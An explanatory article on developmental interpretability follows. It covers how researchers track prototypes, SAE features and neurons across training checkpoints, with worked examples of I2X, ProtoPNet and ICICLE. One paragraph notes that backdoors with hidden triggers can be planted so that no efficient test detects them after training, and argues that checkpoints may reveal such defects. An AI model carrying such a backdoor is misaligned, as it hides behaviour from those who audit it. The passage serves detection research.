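# Following a neural network's prototypes through training: how its evidence forms and changes

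## Checkpoints, prototypes and evidence: what is being followed

A neural network that sorts images or continues text uses internal patterns, such as a stroke in a handwritten digit, a patch of fur, or a word in a certain grammatical role. Training builds these patterns gradually, and some that form early lose their influence before it ends. To study this process, researchers save copies of the network during training and examine which patterns each copy contains and which of them its outputs depend on.

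An image classifier's behaviour depends on its *weights*, millions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training runs batches of labelled images through the network and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the error. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. In *Why Does It Look There?* (2026), for example, Li, Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on MNIST's handwritten digits and analysed it every 40 steps. This gives a series of classifiers, from the untrained network to the finished one, that can all process the same picture of a 7.

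All of these classifiers work in two stages. First, a feature extractor turns the image into a coarse grid. Each cell holds a *feature vector*, a list of numbers describing one region of the image. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, ResNet-50 produces a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers per cell. A classifier head then converts the grid into a probability for each class, which is the model's *confidence* in that class. The picture of a 7 might get 0.5 for "seven" and 0.4 for "two" at one checkpoint, and 0.9 for "seven" at a later one.

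An *attribution* is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method for image networks, works on the feature grid. For each of the 2,048 channels, it computes how fast the score for "seven" would rise if that channel rose, averaged over the cells. It then sums the channels, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. This gives one number per cell, which software stretches over the picture as a heat map, or saliency map. The map shows where the support for "seven" is but not what it consists of. A bright patch at the top of the digit could stand for the horizontal bar, the corner, or both.

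Researchers can identify the pattern by comparing feature vectors with *prototypes*, vectors that each represent a recurring pattern. If thousands of cells from different pictures hold nearly the same vector, the average of those vectors can serve as a prototype, and every cell whose vector is close to it counts as an instance.

Others work with *features*, which are patterns that a model represents internally. A feature can be read from a single neuron or from a direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It approximates an activation vector *x* by *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients *a* are zero for any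 given input. Each feature's vector *d* is its decoder direction, and the full set of features is the dictionary.

None of this shows that a pattern matters to the output. Researchers usually test that by *ablation*, which means removing a feature, or replacing it with an average value, and running the network again. If confidence in "seven" drops, the output depended on that feature.

### Represented, relied on, lasting

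There are three separate questions about a pattern: whether the network represents it, whether the output depends on it, and whether that dependence lasts from one checkpoint to the next. A pattern counts as *evidence* only if the output depends on it, and as *trusted evidence* only if it also keeps supporting the same output.

Class-selective neurons, which respond far more to one class than to the others, show how far the answers can come apart. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed them in ResNet-50 networks that learned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave each neuron a selectivity index,

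SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class, μ_rest its average on all other classes, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 elsewhere scores 0.5. A neuron that responds to one class only scores 1.

ResNet-50 has four successive modules, and average selectivity rose sharply in all of them during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). In the first three, it fell over the next three to five epochs, though not to zero. In the last module, it stayed high. The researchers then set neurons to zero at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, this reduced accuracy more early in training than late; the trend was less clear in the second. A researcher with only the finished network would therefore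 find that setting selective neurons in the earlier layers to zero does comparatively little harm, and would have no sign that these neurons had mattered more earlier in training.

Outside the last module, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating selective ones at every epoch, so those layers never relied mainly on selective neurons. Ranadive and colleagues found better evidence for selective neurons' early role when they added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. Applying the penalty from the start made the network significantly less accurate, while applying it only from the fifth epoch onward made no substantial difference. They could not say why early selectivity helps.

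A network can also represent a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, without relying on it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built artificial data in which a complicated "core" rule always determines the label and a simpler rule, the shortcut, agrees with it a fixed share of the time. They measured how well the network's answers followed each rule and how well a retrained last layer could recover each rule from the network's internals. Even when the two rules agreed 99% of the time, the network's answers eventually followed the core rule perfectly. The shortcut stayed recoverable long after that when the correlation was strong, but at around 60% agreement it faded as the network learned the core rule.

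Such a network can still depend on the shortcut by one measure and not by another. In the idealised network that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the output is the sum of two terms, one for the core rule and one for the shortcut. If the core term has size 3 and the shortcut term size 1, confidence in the right label is about 0.98 when the rules agree and 0.88 when they conflict. Reliance on the shortcut therefore shows up in confidence but not in accuracy, because the network predicts the right label in both cases.

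### Why the finished weights are not enough

The final weights determine everything the finished network does, but training can reach the same weights by different routes. Two features may respond to the same images, and ablating either may lower confidence by the same amount, even though one has supported "seven" since the first hundred steps and the other supported "two" until shortly before the end of training. No measurement on the last checkpoint is guaranteed to distinguish them.

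A final model can retain some trace of its training history. The experiments in *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six successive stages, and the average activations for test prompts about each stage's material fell on a straight line in the order of training. This order reflects how recently the model was trained on the material, but it doesn't show what a given feature did earlier in training.

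Causal claims face the same difficulty. Induction heads are components of language models that continue repeated sequences: after A B C A B, they promote C. Ablating one in a finished model shows that the model depends on it now. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this does not show that the formation of induction heads gave the model its ability to learn from context. Catherine Olsson and colleagues tested that stronger claim in 2022 by intervening on the formation itself. They changed the architecture so that the mechanism could form within a single layer, and one-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop.

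In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies training dynamics, recommends that any analysis run on a trained model also be run on several intermediate checkpoints. She gives an example from her own work, in which text classifiers that differed only in their random seed fell into clusters that generalised differently. The checkpoints gave evidence against the possibility that one cluster just held slow runs that would later join the better one. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly tied to it as training went on, although some others did cross over. Saphra adds that causal claims still require interventions, and that a plain claim such as "this neuron activates when that property is present" does not require looking at the training history.

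In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, propose a research programme to explain why a model developed a behaviour, and then to predict and redirect such developments during training. One objection they address is that models will be deployed before a theory is ready, and that fixes applied after training reduce harm now. They accept that such fixes are often necessary and want to add to them.

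A more speculative argument for checkpoints is that some defects may be visible only while they form. Under cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, that no efficient test will detect afterwards. If ordinary training ever produced a defect like that, checkpoints would be the only place left to look for it. That ordinary training could do so is conjecture, however, and a partly formed defect may be no easier to recognise than a complete one. The approach also has little track record. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all demonstrations of internal warning signs, researchers first analysed the completed mechanism and then looked back for its beginnings.

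Companies rarely give outsiders access to intermediate checkpoints, even when they share some of a model's internals, Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025). Most of this research therefore uses small models, or the few model families whose developers publish the whole series of checkpoints.

Following a network's prototypes through training is part of developmental interpretability, the study of how models come to compute what they do. Barez and colleagues describe two kinds of work in this field: developing mathematical theories of the stages a network passes through, and applying interpretability tools to one checkpoint after another. Tracking prototypes and features is the second kind.

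### Three choices behind every method

Following a pattern through training requires choosing a unit to follow, a rule for deciding when a unit at a later checkpoint is the same one, and a measure of how much the network relies on it. The unit may be a neuron, a prototype or an SAE feature.

The identity rule is the hard part. Training can rearrange a network's internal coordinates, so that a direction which stood for "horizontal bar" at step 1,000 stands for something else, or for nothing in particular, at step 5,000. In the words of Barez and colleagues, a feature found at one checkpoint "has no automatic counterpart" at another, and an SAE fitted to one checkpoint works less well on the next. Methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. There are four main rules:

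- Fix the vocabulary at one checkpoint and describe all the others in its terms, as the I2X framework of Li and colleagues does with prototypes from the finished model.
- Fit a separate vocabulary at each checkpoint and match the entries afterwards, by the similarity of their directions or of the inputs that activate them.
- Fit one vocabulary to several checkpoints jointly, as crosscoders do, so that each feature comes with a version of itself at every checkpoint.
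- Follow units that keep their index because they are part of the model, such as neuron 347 of layer 8.

The rule determines some results in advance. A vocabulary taken from the finished model has no entry for a pattern that vanished halfway through training. Separate vocabularies may fail to match even when the model hasn't changed, because SAEs that start from different random numbers can learn different features. Biderman and colleagues stress this problem. A joint vocabulary always supplies a counterpart at every checkpoint, even if it is a weak one, and a neuron keeps its index even if it comes to respond to something new.

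Measures of reliance differ just as much. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, list probe accuracy and ablation effect as separate curves to plot over training. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from the activations, so its accuracy shows when the concept becomes readable, while the effect of ablating, or removing, a component shows when that component becomes necessary. Attributions such as Grad-CAM fall between the two because they concern the output but don't test necessity by removing anything.

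A weakness of ablation is that it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training. The Gradient essay warns that erratic behaviour under such a shift does not necessarily reflect the network's normal strategy.

Attributions and SAEs need a different check because both can produce plausible results on a network with random weights, as Biderman and colleagues point out. A series of checkpoints has an advantage over a single model here if it includes the untrained network, because researchers can run the same measurement on that network and discount any results that already appear there.

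The spacing of the checkpoints limits what we can learn about whether reliance lasts. The Bau Lab notes suggest 8 to 15 checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals (steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on), which puts most of them early in training. A pattern that appears and disappears between two checkpoints is missed entirely, and one that supports "seven" at both may have supported "two" in between.

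## I2X: how prototype evidence is measured from checkpoint to checkpoint

I2X, short for Interpretability to Explainability, describes every earlier checkpoint in terms taken from the finished network. Li and colleagues developed it to explain why a network focuses on the regions its saliency maps highlight. A saliency map for one picture of a 7 cannot show whether the network uses the same part of the digit in other pictures, or when in training it began to use that part. Some researchers use a second model, such as GPT or CLIP, to describe what the first is doing. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the explanation less faithful to the original network, so I2X uses only the network's own feature vectors, saliency maps and confidences.

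I2X identifies a set of prototypes once, using the finished network, and records where each one occurs in each picture. For every pair of successive checkpoints, it then estimates how strongly a gain in saliency on each prototype is associated with a gain or loss of confidence in each class. The pictures come from what Li and colleagues call the explanation dataset, which is a tenth of the training data, or about 6,000 digits for MNIST.

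### Prototypes from the finished network

If the feature grid has 7 by 7 cells, 6,000 pictures yield 294,000 feature vectors. I2X first shortens them by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors differ most and keeps each vector's coordinates along the first few. K-means clustering then places K centres among the shortened vectors and moves them until the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre stops falling. Position *p* of picture *n* gets the number of its nearest centre:

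z(n, p) = the k for which ‖u(n, p) − μ_k‖ is smallest,

where u(n, p) is the shortened vector and μ_k is the centre of cluster k.

Each centre is an *abstract prototype*, an average that need not match any real image patch. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) describes older classifiers in which each built-in prototype is a single training patch, and a viewer often cannot tell whether the network is comparing its colour or its shape. With a cluster, the viewer can look at many members. If they all show a border between something black and something orange, at different angles and in different animals, it is reasonable to guess that the prototype represents the border. People assign labels such as "centre-right corner of a 7" by looking at the members, so the labels are guesses too, and the later steps use only the cluster's number.

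The researcher has to choose K, the number of centres. Li and colleagues set it to 128 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to capture its greater variety of patterns. If K is too small, the bar and the corner of a 7 end up in the same prototype, and if it is too large, one corner is split into several prototypes that share its influence. PCA involves a less obvious choice, because the directions in which feature vectors differ most are not always the ones that predict the output. PCA could therefore remove a faint feature that the network uses to tell a 4 from a 9. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026), which follows concepts in language models over training, points to supervised versions of PCA that separate the directions that vary most from those that predict the output.

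Under I2X's identity rule, each position in a picture keeps the prototype it received in the clustering. If the finished network's vector at the top right of a picture belongs to prototype 20, I2X treats that position as prototype 20 at step 40, step 80 and every later checkpoint, whatever vector the network produced there at the time.

### How much saliency falls on a prototype

At each checkpoint *t*, Grad-CAM gives every position of a picture a saliency S_t(n, p). The *intensity* of a prototype in that picture is the mean saliency over the positions assigned to it:

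I_t(n, k) = (1 / |P(n, k)|) × Σ S_t(n, p), summed over the positions p in P(n, k),

where P(n, k) is the set of positions in picture n that belong to prototype k, and |P(n, k)| is their number.

Take a picture with only four positions, two for each of two prototypes:

| Position | Prototype | Saliency at the earlier checkpoint | Saliency at the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
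| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Prototype 1 starts with an intensity of (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3 and prototype 2 with (0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.7. At the later checkpoint, their intensities are 0.7 and 0.3. Total saliency is 2.0 at both checkpoints, so saliency has shifted from prototype 2 to prototype 1.

A ResNet-50's classifier head averages the last feature grid over all positions, then takes a weighted sum to score each class. Grad-CAM's values on that grid, before it sets negative ones to zero, therefore add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Setting the vector at one position to zero would lower the score by exactly the value there. Attribution and ablation therefore agree here on how much each position contributes to the score, though they often disagree elsewhere in a network.

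Later steps lose some of this precision. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so a position that counts against "seven" looks the same as one that has no effect. Taking the mean ignores how much of the picture a prototype covers. A prototype with one position at 0.8 has a higher intensity than one with ten positions at 0.5, although the second contributes more than six times as much to the score. Confidence depends on the scores of all the classes, so confidence in "seven" can rise only because the score for "two" has fallen.

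### From intensities to coefficients

I2X next measures how each picture's confidences changed between the two checkpoints. If confidence in "seven" went from 0.4 to 0.6, in "two" from 0.5 to 0.35, and in "nine" from 0.1 to 0.05, the changes are +0.2, −0.15 and −0.05. They add up to zero because confidences always sum to one.

The method then uses the HDBSCAN algorithm to group pictures whose confidences changed in similar ways. Unlike K-means, HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. It finds regions where points are dense and leaves out isolated points as noise. One cluster might contain pictures in which confidence moved from "two" to "seven", and another those in which it moved from "nine" to "four". Grouping evens out the noise in individual saliency maps. But late in training, when most pictures' confidences hardly move, pictures of quite different digits may share one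 large cluster near zero change.

For each cluster *c* and prototype *k*, I2X keeps only the part of a rise in intensity that exceeds a threshold τ:

x_ck = max(0, ΔI_ck − τ),

where ΔI_ck is the change in the prototype's intensity for that cluster. Taking the larger of zero and some number is the operation that the field calls a ReLU. If the four-position picture stands for a whole cluster, the changes are +0.4 and −0.4. With a threshold of 0.1, I2X keeps (0.3, 0).

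The last step is a ridge regression, which looks for coefficients that predict each cluster's confidence changes from these rises and penalises large coefficients. For one class, it minimises

Σ_c (y_c − Σ_k x_ck β_k)² + λ Σ_k β_k²,

where y_c is the cluster's change in confidence for the class, β_k is the coefficient of prototype k, and λ is the strength of the penalty. When there is only one cluster, the solution is simple:

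β_k = x_k y / (Σ_j x_j² + λ).

With λ = 0.01, prototype 1's coefficient for "seven" is 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.6. Prototype 2's is 0. For "two", prototype 1 gets −0.45, and for "nine" −0.15. (The example leaves out the intercept, a constant that regression software often adds. With a single cluster, an intercept would absorb the whole change and leave both coefficients at zero.)

The coefficient of 0.6 predicts a confidence change of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, slightly less than the actual 0.2, because the penalty shrinks coefficients towards zero. The coefficient would be 0.67 without a penalty and 0.33 with λ = 0.09. Coefficient sizes can be compared between two intervals only if the penalty is the same, and even then the penalty shrinks coefficients more where the rises are smaller.

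Repeating this for every class gives one coefficient per prototype and class, and repeating it for every interval shows how each coefficient changes over training. A *specialised* prototype influences one class, while a *shared* prototype influences several. If the regression uses the same clusters and the same penalty for all classes, a prototype's coefficients must sum to zero over the classes, as 0.6, −0.45 and −0.15 do. So no prototype can support every digit, and one that supports both "seven" and "two" must count against at least one other digit.

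A prototype is uncertain when the class it supports changes during training. In one MNIST run, for instance, prototype P-26 switched between "seven" and "two", while P-20 kept supporting "seven". A prototype shared between classes is not necessarily uncertain, since a horizontal stroke might favour both "seven" and "two" over "one" throughout training. Li and colleagues leave a general measure of this uncertainty to future work. Without one, it is hard to say how far a coefficient has to move before it counts as a change in what the network does.

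### When there are more prototypes than clusters

A regression can separate the influence of two prototypes only if the data show them rising separately. On CIFAR-10, each class has 128 coefficients per interval. If HDBSCAN found 20 clusters, there would be 20 equations for 128 unknowns, and infinitely many sets of coefficients could fit equally well. Of these, the penalty selects the set with the smallest sum of squares.

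The worked example shows this on a small scale. Prototype 2 had no recorded rise, so any coefficient would fit the data. It gets zero because the fit favors small coefficients, not because there is evidence that the prototype had no influence.

The penalty also determines how much credit each prototype gets when several rise together. Suppose the rises are (0.3, 0.1) instead of (0.3, 0), again with a confidence gain of 0.2 and λ = 0.01. The coefficients are then 0.55 and 0.18. Multiplied by the rises, they give prototype 1 nine times as much of the predicted gain as prototype 2, although prototype 1's intensity rose only three times as much. This ratio results from penalising squared coefficients, and nothing in the pictures supports it.

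A second cluster helps, but the penalty may still affect the result. Suppose both prototypes rise by 0.3 in one cluster, and confidence in "seven" rises by 0.2. In another cluster, only prototype 1 rises by 0.3, and confidence rises by 0.25. Confidence rose more when prototype 2 did not rise, so prototype 2 appears to count slightly against "seven". With λ = 0.01, its coefficient is −0.07. With λ = 0.1, it is +0.10, because a stronger penalty spreads the credit over both prototypes. Whether a prototype is measured as supporting a class can therefore depend on the choice of λ, which is not part of the network.

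This is more serious for I2X than an error in the size of a coefficient, because I2X calls a prototype uncertain when its support switches from class to class. The number and make-up of the clusters also change between intervals, so a coefficient could change sign between steps 400 and 440 even if the network still uses the prototype in the same way. One check would be to repeat the regression with a range of penalties and on random subsets of the pictures, and to call a prototype uncertain only if the switch still appears.

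### Falls, slow rises and steady reliance

In the worked example, confidence in "seven" rose by 0.2 while saliency moved from prototype 2 to prototype 1. The network may have learned to use prototype 1 for "seven", or prototype 2 may have stopped pulling it towards "two". The ReLU step discards the fall in prototype 2's saliency, so the regression credits only prototype 1. If the regression used the signed changes (+0.4, −0.4) without a threshold and kept the same penalty of 0.01, the coefficients would be +0.24 for prototype 1 and −0.24 for prototype 2. These would allow for both explanations, though they wouldn't show which is correct.

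Discarding falls can also make a prototype look uncertain when it isn't. Suppose that both prototypes support "seven" throughout. In a later interval, prototype 1 rises by 0.4, which adds 0.1 to the confidence, and prototype 2 falls by 0.4, which subtracts 0.2, so confidence drops by 0.1. I2X discards the fall and uses only the rise in prototype 1 and the drop in confidence to calculate a coefficient of 0.3 × (−0.1) / 0.1 = −0.3. Prototype 1's coefficient was +0.6 before, so it now seems to have switched from supporting "seven" to opposing it. This is omitted-variable bias, because the calculation leaves out the fall in prototype 2 that explains the drop and attributes the drop to prototype 1. More clusters would help only if some of them contained the rise without the fall.

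Closely spaced checkpoints can hide gradual changes unless the researcher lowers the threshold along with the spacing. For example, if an intensity rises by 0.08 in each of five successive intervals, it gains 0.4 in total, but with a threshold of 0.1, I2X records zero for each interval. If the researcher compares only the first and last of the six checkpoints, I2X records 0.3.

An I2X coefficient is closer to a rate of change than to a level. If a prototype's intensity stays at 0.7 for the second half of training, its rise is zero in every interval, and so is its coefficient, even though removing the prototype might still ruin the prediction. Coefficients are also pushed towards zero late in training, because confidence in most MNIST digits is then close to 1 and has little room to grow. A coefficient can indicate when a prototype gained influence over a class, but if a run of zeros follows,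 the network may still rely on the prototype or may not. Identifying trusted evidence, which has to keep supporting the same class, therefore requires the intensities as well as the coefficients.

### Maps that explain different classes

A Grad-CAM map explains one particular class. I2X uses the class that the network predicts at the time, which can differ between two checkpoints. In the worked example, "two" led "seven" by 0.5 to 0.4 at the earlier checkpoint, so the first map shows what supported "two", while the second shows what supported "seven". The apparent move of saliency from prototype 2 to prototype 1 is therefore a difference between maps for two classes. Prototype 1 may have supported "seven" just as strongly at the earlier checkpoint, but I2X made no map for "seven" at that point.

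This could produce large changes in measured intensity when the network itself has barely changed. For example, an image's map for "two" might have intensities of (0.3, 0.7) at both checkpoints, and its map for "seven" might have (0.7, 0.3) at both. If confidence in "seven" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, with "two" taking the remainder, the prediction flips from "two" to "seven". I2X then switches maps, and prototype 1's intensity jumps from 0.3 to 0.7.

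Such flips are common early in training, and the pictures involved, 7s that the network still confuses with 2s, are likely among those that interest a researcher most. Keeping only the pictures whose prediction stayed the same would avoid the problem but discard those cases. Computing both maps for the same class, such as the correct label, would be better. The intensities would then describe how support for "seven" developed, including while the network still predicted "two".

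### A vocabulary fixed in hindsight

I2X uses the finished network's vectors only to label places in pictures. It never compares an early feature vector with a late prototype, so it avoids a problem that affects other methods with a fixed vocabulary, which is that the directions representing concepts can rotate during training. *Capsule Lens* (2026) trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions, from scratch and tracked the directions for visual concepts at five layers and six checkpoints. The directions rotated at every layer examined, by broadly similar amounts for different concepts. A vocabulary of late directions would therefore be partly misaligned with early activations.

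*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fits its mappings at the final checkpoint of a model that handles pictures and text, holds them fixed, and then measures how well the model's internals distinguish 32 concepts at earlier checkpoints. A low early score could mean that the model did not yet distinguish a concept, or that it did so in a form the final mapping fails to pick up. By one of the study's measures, one fixed set of concept directions separated the concepts better early in training, and another did so later.

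I2X avoids this problem by making no claim about what the network detects at each checkpoint. At step 40, the intensity of prototype 20 measures only how much the partly trained network relied on the places where the fully trained network will find prototype 20. The partly trained network may have responded to the corner of the 7 there, or just to the presence of ink. The location is also less precise than a heat map suggests, because each cell of ResNet-50's last grid can use information from the whole image.

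Patterns that the network later dropped may have no prototype, but the saliency on them stays in the analysis. K-means assigns every position to some prototype of the finished network, so early saliency on a dropped pattern is credited to whichever prototype later occupies the same place. Suppose a network first separates digits by the thickness of the top stroke and later by its angle. The finished network has a prototype for the angle, and I2X would count the early saliency towards it, so the angle would appear to have been evidence from the start. Because I2X describes training only in terms of the final prototypes, training tends to look like a steady approach to them.

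How often patterns disappear like this in I2X's own networks is an open question. Ranadive and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50s for 90 epochs each, so a vocabulary built at the end of that training would come more than 80 epochs after the early peak in class selectivity. But the peak faded only in the first three modules, and I2X uses the grid from the last one, so this is weak evidence about I2X. The weakly correlated shortcut that faded in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues is more relevant, because a vocabulary built at the end of such a run could easily lack a prototype for it.

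Prototypes taken from an earlier reference checkpoint cover patterns that later vanish but miss those that form afterward. *Capsule Lens* uses epoch 10 as its reference because the untrained network has no meaningful concept directions. A researcher could run I2X twice, once with prototypes from an early checkpoint and once with the usual ones, and compare the results. Positions that share a prototype in the early set but not in the usual set would be good places to look for a dropped pattern. The extra run would need one more clustering but no further training.

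### Responsibility and cause

Li and colleagues state that their method assigns responsibility, not causality, but elsewhere in the paper they use stronger language. They use the word "drive", and they write in a figure caption that prototype P-7, an arc of the digit 9 that resembles part of some 4s, ends up "causing misclassification". The first statement fits the method better, because the regression finds an association: which prototypes gained saliency in the same clusters where confidence changed.

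Part of the association is arithmetic. In a ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM values for a class add up to its score before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero. If the score for "seven" rises, some position must contribute more to the class or count less heavily against it. I2X can help locate that change, but a rise in *some* prototype along with the confidence is to be expected. It is also hard to separate the effects of patterns that usually occur together. The bar and the corner of a 7 appear in nearly every 7, so both can gain saliency even when only one of them is raising the score.

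Li and colleagues cite Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one thing causes another only if changing the first would have changed the second, perhaps with some other circumstances held fixed. The regression changes nothing in the network. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on data without the pictures that contain an uncertain prototype, which is a kind of intervention. But leaving out a picture removes everything in it, so something other than the prototype may explain any change in how the network performs.

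A more direct test would replace the vectors at a prototype's positions with an average vector at every checkpoint and measure how the confidence changes. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* takes a similar interventional approach to concepts in language models, to separate information that a model uses from information that it only represents. For I2X, the test would take little compute, because only the small classifier head has to run again after the replacement. It would capture the contribution of a steadily used prototype even when its intensity no longer rises, and it would show whether P-26's effect really reversed or only appeared to because of the regression.

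## ProtoPNet and ICICLE: prototypes that are trained as part of the network

I2X can only estimate the influence of its abstract prototypes, because the network itself never uses them. A prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, has prototypes built in and computes every class score from how closely parts of the picture match them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the design in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. I2X's developers plan to use ProtoPNet in later work.

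### From similarity to a class score

A ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary image network. Chen and colleagues call the vectors in its 7-by-7 feature grid patches. A prototype is one more vector of the same length. The prototype layer takes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each patch, and converts it into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The prototype's score for the whole picture is the highest similarity anywhere on the grid, so a prototype of a wing stripe can score highly wherever the wing happens to be.

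In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Inverting the formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each class and adds up the products. If a photograph of a woodpecker scores 6.5 on a woodpecker-head prototype and 4.4 on a wing prototype, and both have a weight of 1 for that species, they add 10.9 to its class score. Nothing else contributes to the class scores, so we can calculate the effect of setting a prototype's score to zero without the ablation that an ordinary network would require. Each class score changes by exactly the prototype's original score times its weight for that class.

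ProtoPNet lost little accuracy in the 2018 tests. Depending on the underlying image network, it was between 3.5 percentage points less accurate and 2.9 points more accurate than the same network without prototypes.

### The training cycle

Training has three stages, which can be repeated. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the image network and the prototypes together. Each class has ten prototypes from the start. The last-layer weights stay fixed at 1 from a prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. Besides the usual classification error, the training objective contains two terms:

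- The *cluster cost* is the squared distance from a picture's closest patch to the closest prototype of its own class, averaged over the training pictures. Lowering it gives each picture at least one patch near a prototype of its class.
- The *separation cost* is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. Lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training pictures of its class. The prototype is then identical to the vector of that patch, so the patch can serve as its picture.

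In the third stage, only the last-layer weights change. A penalty on the weights between each prototype and the classes other than its own pulls most of those weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the network to recognise a woodpecker by its resemblance to woodpeckers and to rely less on its lack of resemblance to gulls.

Projection moves the prototypes abruptly, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged under certain conditions. For every prototype, the closest patch in the picture must be the same before and after projection. The prototype may move only a limited fraction of its distance from that patch, and the prototypes of the correct class must already be fairly close to the picture's patches. Every class must have the same number of prototypes, m, with weights of exactly 1 to their own class and 0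 to the others. The score of the correct class can then fall by at most

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and the score of any other class can rise by at most Δ. Here δ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the prototypes may move. If the correct class leads the runner-up by at least 2Δ, it stays ahead.

This guarantee covers only very confident predictions. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class, the required lead is always more than 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. This makes the correct class over a million times as probable as the runner-up. The guarantee also doesn't apply at the first projection, because the weights to other classes are still −0.5 and don't meet the theorem's condition. Many predictions that the theorem doesn't cover probably survive projection too, but anyone who follows a ProtoPNet through training should check by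 measuring accuracy just before and just after each projection.

### What a log of training could record

*ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023), which adapts the design to recordings of brain activity, reports that the original ProtoPNet projected its prototypes only at epochs 10, 20 and 30. Between those epochs, a prototype is a free vector that doesn't exactly match any image patch. A researcher can still look up the nearest patch at epoch 15, for example, but that patch only approximates the prototype, and the distance between them measures how rough the approximation is.

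For every prototype and checkpoint, a log could record how far the vector has moved since the last checkpoint, which training patch is nearest and how near it is, and the prototype's weight for each class. The nearest patch can change even if the vector stays still, because the image network changes too. Suppose that feature vectors have only two numbers and that a prototype stays at (0.8, 0.2) from epoch 10 to epoch 15. A training photograph of its class shows a bird with a striped wing sitting on a branch. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities might be:

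| Patch | Vector at epoch 10 | Similarity | Vector at epoch 15 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing stripe | (0.8, 0.2) | 9.2 | (0.6, 0.5) | 2.2 |
| Branch | (0.5, 0.6) | 1.6 | (0.7, 0.3) | 3.9 |

At epoch 10, projection makes the prototype identical to the wing stripe. Five epochs later, the prototype is closer to the branch and responds most strongly to it, but the log would show no movement and an unchanged weight.

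If nothing else changed before epoch 20, the projection at that epoch would move the prototype only 0.14, to (0.7, 0.3). Its official picture would switch from a wing to a branch, at least five epochs after the change in what it responds to. A prototype can also move a long way and keep the same nearest patch if training shifts all the vectors in the same direction.

A log of the class weights alone can miss changes in a prototype's influence, because the weights stay fixed during gradient descent and change only in the last-layer stage. In the example, the prototype's contribution to the class score for this photograph falls from 9.2 to 3.9 while its weight stays at 1. A log should therefore include each prototype's score multiplied by its weight, measured on a fixed set of pictures.

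Unlike an I2X prototype, a ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class before training begins, and projection considers only patches from that class. Its continued support for that class is therefore weak evidence that the network found a reliable cue. The prototype's history is more informative about what it responds to.

Recording several nearest patches would help here. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same part of the bird and mostly come from the prototype's own class. When the patches came from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually represented background, and an automatic procedure could remove it after training. Running the same test at every checkpoint could show when a prototype began to represent background.

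### ICICLE: when new classes arrive

Prototypes change more when a network learns new classes after it has finished learning the old ones. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023) studied this for ProtoPNets in *ICICLE*. They divided the 200 bird species into 4, 10 or 20 tasks and trained the network on one task after another, without keeping any pictures from earlier tasks. Networks trained this way tend to forget the old classes. Rymarczyk and colleagues point out that the explanations can change too. For example, a prototype that highlighted a bird's head after the first task may highlight something else after the third.

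They call this *interpretability concept drift* and define it as the average change in a prototype's similarity over all positions of a picture:

drift = average of |s_before − s_after|.

For the wing and the branch in the example above, the measure is about 4.7, even though the prototype never moved. It suits this purpose better than the distance a vector has moved, because it compares responses.

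To counter the drift, ICICLE keeps a copy of the network from before the new task, runs the new pictures through both versions, and penalises differences between the two in similarity to the old prototypes. The penalty applies only where the similarity is highest, which in the main experiments is a single position out of 49.

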